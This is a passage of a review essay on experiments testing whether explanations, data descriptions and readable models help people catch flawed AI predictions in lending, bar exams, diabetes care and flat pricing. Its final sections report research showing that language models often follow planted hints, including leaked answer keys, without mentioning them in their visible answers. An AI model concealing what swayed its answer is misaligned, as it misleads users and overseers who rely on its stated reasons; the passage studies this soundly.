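In each of two rounds, participants saw ten applicants and the model's predictions. Some also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed. The model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. To measure how equal the participants' own decisions were, the researchers used

parity = share of women accepted / share of men accepted

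The model's parity was 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. A parity below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact in US anti-discrimination law.

The researchers did not mention fairness until the first round was over. They then told everyone that the model had failed the 80% test. They also told some of those who saw universities which colleges were mostly attended by women. The significant effects were:

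| Change | Model that uses gender | Model that uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Add explanations | People see the unfairness more often, but parity falls | No change in perceived fairness, and parity falls |
| Disclose the bias, without explanations | No change | No change |
| Disclose the bias and the link to women's colleges, without explanations | Not applicable | People see the unfairness more often, but parity does not change |
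| Disclose the bias, with explanations | People accept more women, but parity does not change significantly | People rate the model as less fair, and parity rises |
| Disclose the bias and the link, with explanations | Not applicable | People see the unfairness more often, and parity rises |

Explanations on their own made decisions less equal in both versions, because participants accepted fewer women. This happened even when the chart showed gender and more participants recognised that the model was unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalise the predictions, and written comments give this some support. Participants without charts judged universities by what they already thought of them, while some with charts wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college. Even after the disclosure, one participant reasoned that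 "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Disclosure worked best alongside explanations. A participant who knew which colleges were women's colleges could see from the chart when attending one had counted against an applicant. But people who had both explanations and disclosure did not reach significantly better parity than people who had neither, so disclosure seems mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since no group did the second round without first receiving a disclosure.

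A developer has to know about a bias to disclose it. Goyal and colleagues accept that correcting the model would be better, but note that an organisation may not have access to the model's internals. A hospital or bank that buys a model might be in this position, but it could still measure the model's decisions for different groups and give staff the results.

In every version, people and the model together made more equal decisions than the model alone, although explanations on their own reduced this improvement.

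### Accurate information that hides the flaw

Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations misdescribed the model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether accurate information could also lead people to support a bad model. Their model predicted that every Black man taking the US bar exam, the licensing exam for lawyers, would fail and that everyone else would pass.

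The model was right 93.7% of the time. Most candidates pass, so a model that predicted a pass for everybody would have been right more often, 94.8% of the time. The researchers deliberately left out this comparison and any measure that would have revealed the model's reliance on race and gender.

They assigned 83 online participants to three groups. Each participant reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass:

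- The baseline group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction, and a note about who had built the model.
- Another group also saw figures on the model's accuracy.
- The remaining group saw all of this, plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and profiles of three similar candidates.

The similar candidates came with their real exam results, not the model's predictions for them. This made it harder to notice that the model predicted every Black man would fail, because many of them had passed.

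People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also wrongly followed it more often. On the researchers' scales, they trusted the model more than the baseline group did (25.3 versus 16.8) and were more satisfied with the explanation than either of the other groups. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more. No participant worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

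Participants rated the model's fairness on race and on gender, its overall bias and its ethics. Only the race ratings differed significantly between the groups, averaging 3.9 out of 7 in the baseline group and 4.8 in both other groups. The evidence that extra detail increases agreement and trust is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes a model look fairer.

Correll and colleagues chose an extreme case, in which nothing on the screen described the model's actual grounds. A faithful list of influential inputs would have shown only race and gender, and the law students' reactions suggest that many people would have rejected the model. But many real explanations include the same kinds of extra details, such as accuracy figures and training examples similar to the case being decided, and regulators recommend some of them. A developer could follow that advice and unintentionally make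 a flaw harder to find.

### Whether people read explanations at all

All of these experiments rely on the assumption that participants look at the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) made the same assumption in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* until they examined their data. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that the university could offer help. Each person made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people, who each judged 15 students. The AI was wrong about four of these students by design, but the researchers did not make it rely on any particular wrong ground.

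In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who saw it, 87% did not follow it. The researchers now think they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read further. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

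Participants spent about half as long on the suggestion when it agreed with their first choice. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it makes a model that uses the wrong grounds harder to spot, because a doctor who already agrees with an output has nothing except a close look at the suggestion to make them question the model.

Longer explanations held people's attention but didn't make them much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. When the AI disagreed with them, people who saw a text explanation had about 6.5 times the odds of changing their minds, compared with people who saw none. But among people without experience of AI, almost as many were persuaded by text explanations to adopt a wrong suggestion (73.3%) as a right one (76.7%).

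The study was exploratory, and a change of model between rounds could explain some of the difference between formats. The groups with no explanation or with highlighted data came from the first round, where the researchers had scripted the AI's suggestions. The groups with charts or text came from the second round, which used a real but deliberately weakened model. Spillner and colleagues also found that participants improved from 65.5% to 72.3% correct after seeing the suggestions, which is about the same as the AI's accuracy on its own (11 of 15 cases, or 73%).

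### Errors that a user can see for herself

People did better when they could compare the model's grounds with something they could see. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested concept bottleneck models, which first predict features that people can name and then base their answer on those features. In blackjack, for example, the model first predicts the total of the player's hand and then recommends a move. Unlike the concept scores in Adebayo and colleagues' study, these explanations show which features the model predicts are present in the current case.

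The researchers gave 104 people without professional experience either an accurate model, which chose the best move 98.9% of the time, or an inaccurate one, which did so 81.3% of the time. They trained the inaccurate model on cards with unusual aces and sevens so that it would make more mistakes with a standard deck. Players could see their own cards, so they could tell when the model had misread them.

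| | Players' accuracy without explanations | Players' accuracy with concept explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Inaccurate model | 78.1% | 81.4% |

Across both models, concept explanations significantly improved the players' accuracy (one-sided test, p = 0.042). The smaller improvement for the inaccurate model is weak evidence on its own, because each group had only about 13 people.

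Some players could also correct a concept and see whether the model's advice changed. These players were able to find the model's errors. About two-thirds of the corrections were to the inaccurate model, and players kept correcting the concepts it got wrong but gradually stopped changing the ones it got right. However, players who made corrections did not play significantly better than those who didn't, and they agreed with the model more often. Furby and colleagues think this agreement was sometimes due to misplaced trust.

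A player can confirm a card total directly, much like tracing Fok and Weld's path through a maze. This is easier than judging whether a model should rely on age or a lactate order. A model could also read every card correctly and still follow a bad strategy, which a display of card totals would not reveal.

### What helped people find the flaw

None of these experiments varied suspicion, visibility, expertise, attention and faithfulness together, so judging which matters most requires comparing studies with different tasks and participants.

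Some of the clearest evidence concerns whether explanations are faithful to the model. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, groups of students judged the same model, and trust was about 10% when the explanation mentioned race and gender but at least 70% when it did not. The students could not have learned what the explanation left out through care or legal knowledge alone, without being able to question or test the model.

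Users also have to see a flaw and recognize it as one. Goyal and colleagues' charts showed participants both gender and university. Participants knew what gender meant, but university only looked like gender bias once they knew which colleges were for women. One participant thought Bryn Mawr might be a women's college but couldn't tell from the charts whether the prediction was biased.

Suspicion helps with both problems because people then know what to look for, but it isn't enough on its own. In the 2022 dog-breed study, a warning did not lead participants to reject the faulty model, whether it came without explanations, with maps or with influential training examples. People can also be warned only about flaws that somebody has thought of. To catch an unknown flaw, a user depends on the explanation showing something she happens to recognise as odd, as the pneumonia team did with asthma.

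These studies provide much less evidence about expertise. About half the participants in the 2022 study had trained a model, but those who had no warning still did not conclusively reject the faulty model. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people with experience of AI adopted wrong suggestions less often than those without it (32.3% against 40.2%). They also adopted right suggestions slightly less often (47.1% against 51.0%), so they may just have been more sceptical in general.

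Subject expertise should matter more, because it helps people recognise unsuitable reasons. Furby and colleagues also tested 12 dermatology clinicians, who each diagnosed ten skin images with the help of a concept model that classified seven of them correctly. The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time, but all of them saw explanations and none worked without the model, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped.

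Clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they adjusted a concept, compared with 81.8% when they made no adjustment. Furby and colleagues interpret this as better-judged trust, because the lower figure is closer to the model's accuracy. But the clinicians chose which cases to adjust, and may have picked the ones they already doubted.

Attention matters most for single decisions, when a doctor has much less time than someone auditing the whole model. Adding detail to an explanation is unlikely to solve this, because it can make the explanation more persuasive and gives the doctor more to read before she reaches the relevant part.

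### What these experiments cannot show

It is tempting to conclude that participants who accepted a flawed model made a mistake. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can say this only if a perfectly rational person in the participant's place could have worked out the best decision. She would have to know which states of the world are possible, how the information on her screen relates to them, what she can choose, and how the researchers will score her choice. She could then pick the action a with the highest expected score:

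expected score of a = sum over all states θ of P(θ | v) × S(a, θ)

Here v is the information she has seen, P(θ | v) is the probability of state θ given that information, and S(a, θ) is the score for choosing option a when the state is θ. A decision can be good by this standard and still turn out badly, as in Fok and Weld's loan example.

Hullman and colleagues applied the standard to 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people decided badly in some way, but only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information to support that conclusion.

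The problem is easy to see in the dog-breed experiments. Suppose that one model in five is faulty, and that the maps look odd for 80% of faulty models but also for 50% of sound ones. After seeing an odd map, a rational tester would put the chance of a fault at

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.56, or about 29%

Whether a tester should reject the model depends on how much harm a faulty model would do and how much the company would lose by rejecting a sound one. If she knows neither of these things, nor how common faulty models are, she could reasonably choose 3 out of 5 even if she understood the map.

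In the loan experiment, Goyal and colleagues asked participants to predict repayment, and had assigned borrowers' genders so that women were more often late. Following the biased model would therefore tend to make predictions more accurate, and explanations did increase accuracy. In the first round, nobody had told participants that equal treatment was also a goal. Their less equal decisions would harm women if a lender acted on them, but they don't show that participants failed at the task they were given.

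This criticism doesn't undermine the comparisons between randomly assigned groups. Explanations that left out race made law students more willing to deploy a discriminatory model, and extra details made people agree with the bar exam model more often. But we often can't tell from the experiments how far participants fell short of the best possible decision, or whether they misread the explanation, ignored it, or understood it and had a different goal.

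Planted flaws also differ from the ones an overseer is likely to encounter. Researchers make them strong to be sure the model relies on them, and they show participants faulty models far more often than a hospital would expect to see one. A real model may rely on an unsuitable input for only a few patients and be right about most others. An overseer might see hundreds of sensible outputs before the first bad one, and may have stopped reading the explanations by then.

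Most of these studies also measured whether people would reject or distrust a whole model, while a doctor or loan officer usually decides about one person, using a model her employer has already chosen. She may recognise that the model is bad and still not overrule it. When Goyal and colleagues' charts showed that the model used gender, more participants called it unfair, but they accepted fewer women.

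## Experiments on judging training data and unfamiliar cases

A user who reads a description of a model's training data might foresee that the model will fail on people the data barely cover. She might also notice the problem later, when she is deciding about someone who seems unlike the people in the data. Researchers have tested data descriptions mainly by asking people what they think of a system or by letting them change its training data. For unfamiliar cases, they have measured how closely people follow the model.

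### What people make of a data description

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) wrote data descriptions for people without technical training. They started from datasheets, which are meant for engineers, and shortened them to five headings: collection, demographics, recommended uses, potential problems and general information. Each heading opened into a list of questions with short answers. For example, a reader could ask how many pictures a set of faces contained and learn that it had 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people.

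They first interviewed 17 people, only two of whom were machine-learning experts, and showed them an early version. Everyone liked the idea, and 16 said such a description could affect their trust in a system. Nine didn't know that these systems could be unfair, and one of them reasoned that computers are accurate and so should be fair. One expert worried that a heading for problems would make people complain even if the system was fair.

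Anik and Bunt then lengthened most of the answers and removed three questions that participants had understood but not found useful: who created the data set, who paid for it and who maintains it. The American HTI-1 rule required developers to disclose similar facts about their tools. A hospital's purchasing committee might find such facts useful even if ordinary readers have little use for them.

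In the main study, 27 people read about four invented systems. Two had training data with obvious problems, such as small samples, uneven numbers by gender or race, and a history of complaints about the data. These systems recommended bail decisions and recognised facial expressions. The other two, which recommended university admissions and identified speakers by voice, had fairly balanced data. After reading each description, participants rated the system. The median ratings were:

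| | Scale | Midpoint | Balanced data | Data with problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 24 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 16 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of its training | 1–7 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1–7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and experience with machine learning had no significant effect. The ratings changed in the right direction, but only modestly. Even when the description showed obvious problems, the median trust rating was above the midpoint of the scale.

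The data may not explain the whole difference, because the problems always appeared in the same two systems. People may trust a computer less when it recommends bail than when it recognises voices, whatever data its developers used. The researchers could have separated these effects by swapping the good and bad descriptions for half the participants. They also had no group without descriptions, because they preferred to cover a wider range of systems.

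Anik and Bunt put problems in some of the descriptions, but they did not score participants on finding a particular flaw or on predicting which people a system would get wrong. The systems were hypothetical, so there were no outputs to check such predictions against. The researchers acknowledge that they collected only ratings and interviews, not data on behaviour.

One interview shows why scoring would have been difficult. A participant with machine-learning experience noticed that most applicants in the admissions data were from Canada and expected the system to favour Canadian students. The researchers had intended this to be one of the balanced descriptions. The participant may still have been right, because data can be balanced by gender but include very few foreign applicants. Whether that is a flaw depends on who applies to the university.

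Most participants (22 of 27) said their trust depended on what the description contained. The other five said that simply having a description increased their trust, because it showed that the organisation was being open. A developer with poor data could benefit from this reaction. In the "Trust Junk" experiment, accurate but irrelevant details similarly increased agreement with a discriminatory model. Three of the nine experts said they could not judge fairness from the data alone and also wanted to know how the system reached its decisions.

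*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation with 45 health workers and 51 patients. Participants preferred displays that included charts of a patient's measurements beside those of all patients in the records. Such a chart could show a nurse that her patient is unusual. But the study compared how understandable, useful, actionable and trustworthy the explanations were, and did not test whether anyone caught a prediction that was wrong because the patient was unusual.

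### Letting health workers change the data

A stricter test is to give people data with known faults and see what they do about them. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 nurses, paramedics and other health workers in Slovenia to improve a model that predicted diabetes. Its data came from 768 women of the Pima, a Native American people, and had eight inputs. Many values were wrongly recorded as zero, some were extreme, and too few of the patients had diabetes. At the start, the model's predictions were correct for 80% of test patients.

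Participants had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. They could change the data by hand, either removing an input or excluding patients whose values fell outside chosen limits. They could also pick problems from a list and let the software correct them. After each change, the software retrained the model and showed its new accuracy.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three dashboards. One described the data, with a chart of each input, a note of extreme values and an overall quality score. Another described the model, with its most important inputs and main decision rules. The last combined both. The table gives the share of attempted changes that raised the model's accuracy above its starting level:

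| Dashboard | Participants | Successful changes by hand | Successful automated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 25 | 64% | 43% |
| Model only | 27 | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 18 | 75% | 59% |

People who saw both kinds of information finished with significantly more accurate models than either other group. Of these people, 88.8% improved on the starting accuracy, but they also found the task more demanding.

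It is less clear whether describing the data helped more than describing the model. The two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. *EXMOS* reports that 59.25% of the data group and 40% of the model group improved the model, but these percentages do not fit the stated group sizes. A share of 59.25% would be 16 of 27 people, and 40% would be 10 of 25, so the paper may have switched either the percentages or the sizes.

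Although some groups improved the model more than others, they did not differ significantly on a test of how the system worked, on how well they felt they understood it, or on trust. The groups were small, so modest differences would have been hard to detect, but the people who improved the model most may have succeeded partly by trying changes until its score rose.

Participants could change the model as many times as they liked, and the researchers asked them to finish with the version that scored highest on the test patients. The test patients therefore became tuning data, and the final score was no longer an independent check. Someone who tries enough changes will probably find one that raises the score by luck, and that change may not improve the model's performance on new patients.

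The task also gave participants no reason to ask whom the data represented. Every patient in the data was a Pima woman over 21, but the participants worked in Slovenia, where about half of their patients would be men. This seriously limits the model's use, but a nurse who noticed it could not have earned a higher score by pointing it out. She also couldn't have fixed it, because she could only remove or adjust existing records.

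In separate interviews with 30 other health workers, one participant did recognise a fault in the data. This person saw so many zeros that they wondered whether the problem lay with the system and not the patients. The pneumonia researchers had a similar suspicion when they investigated the strange curve for heart rate. In both cases, people could see individual inputs and knew what values were plausible.

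Another participant trusted the system more after removing the extreme values, which is less reassuring. A blood pressure of zero is plainly an error, but a very high glucose reading may be genuine. If users delete patients with such readings, the data look cleaner, but the model learns less about the sickest people.

### Changes that made the model worse

In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) compared changing the data by hand with using automated corrections. They recruited 74 health workers online and randomly assigned half to each method. Both groups had ten minutes to improve another diabetes model trained only on data from women, and saw information about both the data and the model.

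| | Changes by hand | Automated corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who improved the model | 84% | 67% |
| Changes that improved the model | 71% | 51% |

Even in the more successful group, 29% of changes failed to improve the model. Some participants in that group became sceptical when their changes made the model less accurate, and others thought it too risky to alter medical data directly.

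Participants could see these failures because the accuracy on the screen fell, but other harmful changes might not have lowered it noticeably. *EXMOS* gives the example of a user who thinks the training data should not include patients over 80. If there are few such patients in the test data, removing them from training will hardly change the overall accuracy. But a hospital that later used the model on an 85-year-old would be relying on training data that no longer represented patients of that age.

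People who changed the data by hand scored significantly higher on a test of how the system worked after the task than before it, while the automated group did not improve significantly. But the two groups' gains did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that working by hand teaches people more. Trust hardly changed in either group, and people who built more accurate models did not trust them significantly more.

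Participants in both groups wrote that a higher data quality score made them more confident in the predictions. In *EXMOS*, this kind of score measures faults such as extreme values, duplicated information and uneven numbers of patients with and without the disease. The data contain no men, and correcting all of these faults would not change that. A good score is therefore not evidence that the data suit a hospital's patients.

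Both papers recommend that groups of experts approve changes before they take effect, and that users be able to undo them. Group approval would protect a model from one person's mistake, but only if someone in the group asked which patients were missing from the data. It would also mean that a doctor deciding about a single patient could not change the data alone and would still have to use the model the group approved.

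### Following a model on unfamiliar cases

That doctor needs to rely on the model less when her patient is unlike those in its data. Ordinary experiments can't show whether people do this, because researchers usually split one data set at random into training and test cases. Participants then see only cases that resemble the training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that this gives the model too much of an advantage and leaves people few chances to contribute something it has missed.

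Researchers tested people on cases both like and unlike the model's training data. For example, researchers can train a model only on older defendants, then ask people to use it on both older and younger ones. In two of the three data sets, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. In the third, they guessed people's professions from short biographies, which is much easier.

On familiar cases, people with the model did worse than the model alone in all three data sets. On unfamiliar defendants, they occasionally did slightly better than the model. This gives some support to the idea that people can help when a model is used on cases it was not built for, but the gap can also narrow just because the model got worse. Suppose the model is right on 80% of familiar cases and people using it are right on 75%. On unfamiliar cases, the model might fall to 64% and the people to 65%.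 The people would then outperform the model while making more mistakes than they did on familiar cases.

People's agreement with the model is more informative about whether they noticed a problem. They agreed with it less often on unfamiliar defendants and were also less likely to follow its wrong predictions. This suggests less overreliance, but they could also have become more sceptical of all its predictions. If agreement fell from 80% to 70% for both right and wrong predictions, people would be no better at telling them apart. Agreement has to fall more for wrong predictions than for right ones to show better detection.

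For biographies, by contrast, people agreed with the model more on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, so users do not automatically become more cautious when a model is used outside the conditions it was trained for. Liu and colleagues note that this may be because people have stronger intuitions of their own about professions.

*To Err Is AI!* (2024), which studies how to help people judge when to rely on AI, describes this situation as common in practice. It cites Liu and colleagues' experiment and Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!*, which tested reliance under covariate shift.

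In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested whether a model's stated accuracy on held-out data affects laypeople's trust in it. They measured trust by people's ratings and by how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's. Liu and colleagues report that both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe for themselves affect trust. An accuracy figure measured at a city hospital could therefore increase trust in the model at a rural hospital where that figure no longer holds.

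Liu and colleagues also let some participants change a detail about a person and see how the prediction changed. In principle, this could reveal that the model behaves strangely for younger defendants. Being able to experiment this way did not make people's decisions more accurate, although participants found the help more useful. In the tasks about defendants, participants who could experiment were more likely to name age and race as important and less likely to identify the inputs that mattered most statistically. They also made more mistakes when they overruled the model.

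These details come from an exploratory analysis, but they contrast with the results from a small group of law students who questioned a bail model. Those students knew to ask about race, and most decided not to trust the model. People who don't have a particular fault in mind may use such a tool to look for support for what they already believe.

### A readable model and unusual flats

In the experiments on planted flaws, explanations often failed because they hid what the model actually based its predictions on. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* by showing people the model itself. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side.

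All participants saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as its size and its distance from the subway. The model was a weighted sum of its inputs. For some participants it used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and for others all eight facts. Half of those who had a model could see the weights, and the other half saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The researchers chose models and flats for which the versions gave the same rounded prediction in almost every case, so that any difference in behaviour would come from how they presented the model.

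In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 flats and then judged 12 more. The first ten of these were ordinary, and the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. So it predicted $700,000 more for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms than for the same flat with one bathroom.

The problem here is how well the training data represent this particular case. One bedroom is common and three bathrooms are possible, but the model's simple sum does not work for the combination. A user with a rough idea of what people pay for can see this without knowing statistics.

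Participants who could see the simple model were best at predicting its outputs, so they had learned something about how it worked. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have helped them. They also reported slightly more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, but this difference did not show in their estimates.

For the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the model's workings corrected its prediction significantly less than people who could not. The researchers had invented this flat, so it had no real price, but people without a model gave lower estimates. For the flat with two bathrooms, which was real, people who could see the workings made larger errors than those who could not, and people without a model did best.

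| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Participants | What happened on the unusual flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; actual New York prices | 1,250 | People who could see the workings corrected the model less |
| 2 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country | 750 | The same |
| 3 | People made their own estimates first | 1,000 | People who could see the workings corrected the model better than in the first two experiments |
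| 4 | A note told some people that a flat was unusual | About 800 | Without the note, people who could see the workings again corrected the model less; with it, the difference almost disappeared |

### Why showing more can hide an error

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the likely cause is information overload. People busy reading and adding up a list of amounts may not stop to ask whether a flat with one bedroom should have three bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, a note about the odd layout removed almost all of the disadvantage, which fits this explanation. The researchers also looked back at the first two experiments and found that, on ordinary flats, people who saw the workings of the eight-input model were the least able to predict its outputs, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest errors.

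The model's prediction also seems to have acted as an anchor. People who saw its high price gave higher estimates than people without a model, even when they adjusted that price downwards. This happened whether or not they could see the model's workings, so anchoring can't explain why seeing them made people's estimates worse.

Another possibility, which the researchers had considered before the first experiment, is that people trust a calculation more once they can follow it. If this were the main cause, people should also have followed the simple, visible model more closely on ordinary flats, but they did not.

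A list of amounts also draws attention to what a model includes. Participants could read that a bathroom added $350,000, but the list did not show that the model ignored the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms. Although the display was completely faithful to the model, they still had to supply the knowledge that the model lacked, as in Chen and colleagues' example of the alien.

These results do not show that readable models are worse for every purpose. An auditor with a day to study the model could easily notice how much it adds for bathrooms and ask what happens in a flat with only one bedroom. The participants were laypeople who were paid a small amount to work through a series of flats. Doctors know much more about their patients than the participants knew about the flats, though they may have as little time for each one.

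### Two ways to draw attention to the case

The third experiment suggests that users should make their own judgement before they see the model's. This may help them notice what is odd about a case before the model's details distract them. The researchers measured how much people then moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

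Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ meaningfully between the simplest visible model and the eight-input black box, so seeing how the model worked did not make people follow its advice more.

The evidence that estimating first improves detection is less direct, because the researchers compared this experiment with earlier ones instead of randomly assigning people to estimate first or not. Participants in this experiment also practised on three flats instead of ten, and the unusual flats no longer came last. Any of these changes might have contributed.

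Estimating first also weakens the argument that explanations save work, because a doctor who has to assess every patient before looking at the score has already done most of that work herself.

A note that a case is unusual takes much less effort to use, and the fourth experiment tested it against mistakes that the researchers knew about. But the researchers had picked out the unusual flats themselves, so they knew the notes were right. In a hospital, software would have to pick out the unusual patients, and many of its warnings would be false if it used distance to the training data or a similar score. After dismissing dozens of false warnings, people might not respond to the next one as these participants did.

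### Perception, reliance and correct detection

These experiments measured different things, and only some of them bear on whether an overseer can catch an error:

| Study | What people thought | Whether they followed the model | Whether they caught a known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anik and Bunt | Less trust and lower fairness ratings for systems whose data had problems | Not measured | Not scored |
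| *EXMOS* | No significant difference in trust between dashboards | Not measured | Indirectly, through changes that raised accuracy |
| Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert | No significant change in trust | Not measured | Indirectly, through changes that raised accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | Interactive explanations seemed more useful | Less often for unfamiliar defendants, more often for unfamiliar biographies | They followed fewer wrong predictions about unfamiliar defendants |
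| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | In one experiment, slightly more confidence in the simple, visible model | No more closely on ordinary flats when they could see the simple model | They corrected errors on unusual flats less when they could see the workings |

The experiments on flats provide the most direct evidence on whether people can detect a model's failures, because the researchers knew where the model failed and randomly assigned whether people saw its workings. But these experiments tested notes about individual cases, not a description of the training data. In the diabetes studies, health workers did see data with known faults, but higher accuracy on the screen does not prove that they identified those faults.

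Researchers could test a data description directly by giving the city hospital's deterioration model to two groups of doctors at the rural hospital and telling only one group that the training data excluded maternity patients. If the description works, the informed group should reject more of the false alarms about healthy pregnant women than the other group does, but still accept correct alerts about everyone else. None of the studies in the table made this kind of comparison.

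## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Most of the models in the experiments so far made one kind of prediction from a fixed set of inputs. A language model generates text, and the same model can suggest a diagnosis, summarise a loan file and grade an essay. This makes it harder to check both its fit with a user's goals and the representativeness of its training data. If a user asks for reasons, the model generates an explanation that may not match how it produced the answer. Its training data are vast, mostly undisclosed and not collected for any one of these tasks, so a user can't compare them with her own patients, as the rural hospital could with the city hospital's records.

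Many recent models also generate a long reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem before they answer. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace, so users who hope to find the model's real grounds in the trace may not be able to read it in full.

### Judging answers to exam problems

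The same paper tested whether traces, summaries and other generated explanations help people spot wrong answers. High-school graduates each judged a language model's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted participants who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

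The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. They defined false trust as

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
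| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, but their figures don't support this. By their definition, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. Compared with that group, people who saw traces accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones, so their false trust rate was lower even though they caught no more errors. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and only by about four percentage points.

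People who saw arguments on both sides did best, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

Knowing the subject seems to have mattered more than any explanation. People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time when they had said they knew the solution immediately, and 47% of the time when they had said they couldn't solve the problem.

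After each problem, the researchers also asked whether the explanation had helped people understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces. But the one-sided arguments contained no information about how the model had reached its answer, because a second model wrote them. The researchers gave that model the problem and the answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

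This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a model's rationale to check what its answer is based on. A doctor who does so is judging whether someone could make a good case for the answer, and even if the case is convincing, she learns little about what the model relied on.

People judged answers more accurately when they found the reasoning trace unhelpful. In those cases, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct.

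### Influences that the answer leaves out

To find out how often a model's answer omits something that swayed it, researchers can plant an influence and look for it in the text. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, added misleading hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 models that anyone can download. One kind of hint was a professor's opinion, and another was information from a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint:

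| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answer would have seen no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The models varied a lot. GPT-OSS-120B followed the hint 819 times and never mentioned it in an answer. The kind of hint also mattered. When models followed the professor's hint, they mentioned it in both the trace and the answer in 58.8% of cases, but when the hint was improperly obtained information, it usually appeared only in the trace.

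Suppose a doctor describes a patient's symptoms to a language model and adds that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. The model answers "pneumonia" and lists only the symptoms as reasons, although the colleague's suspicion also influenced its answer. The doctor may then mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

Young's figures are rough because a search for words such as "professor" or "pattern" misses paraphrases and picks up those words when they are used for other purposes. Young also counted every case in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer, though it might have made some of those mistakes without the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a stricter test that counts only cases where the model changed its original answer to the hinted one. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that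 a model may mention a hint just to compare it with an answer that the hint did not affect.

Access to the full trace would help but would not solve the problem. Young cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which two models' reasoning revealed some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

### Is a generated rationale a basis that doctors can review?

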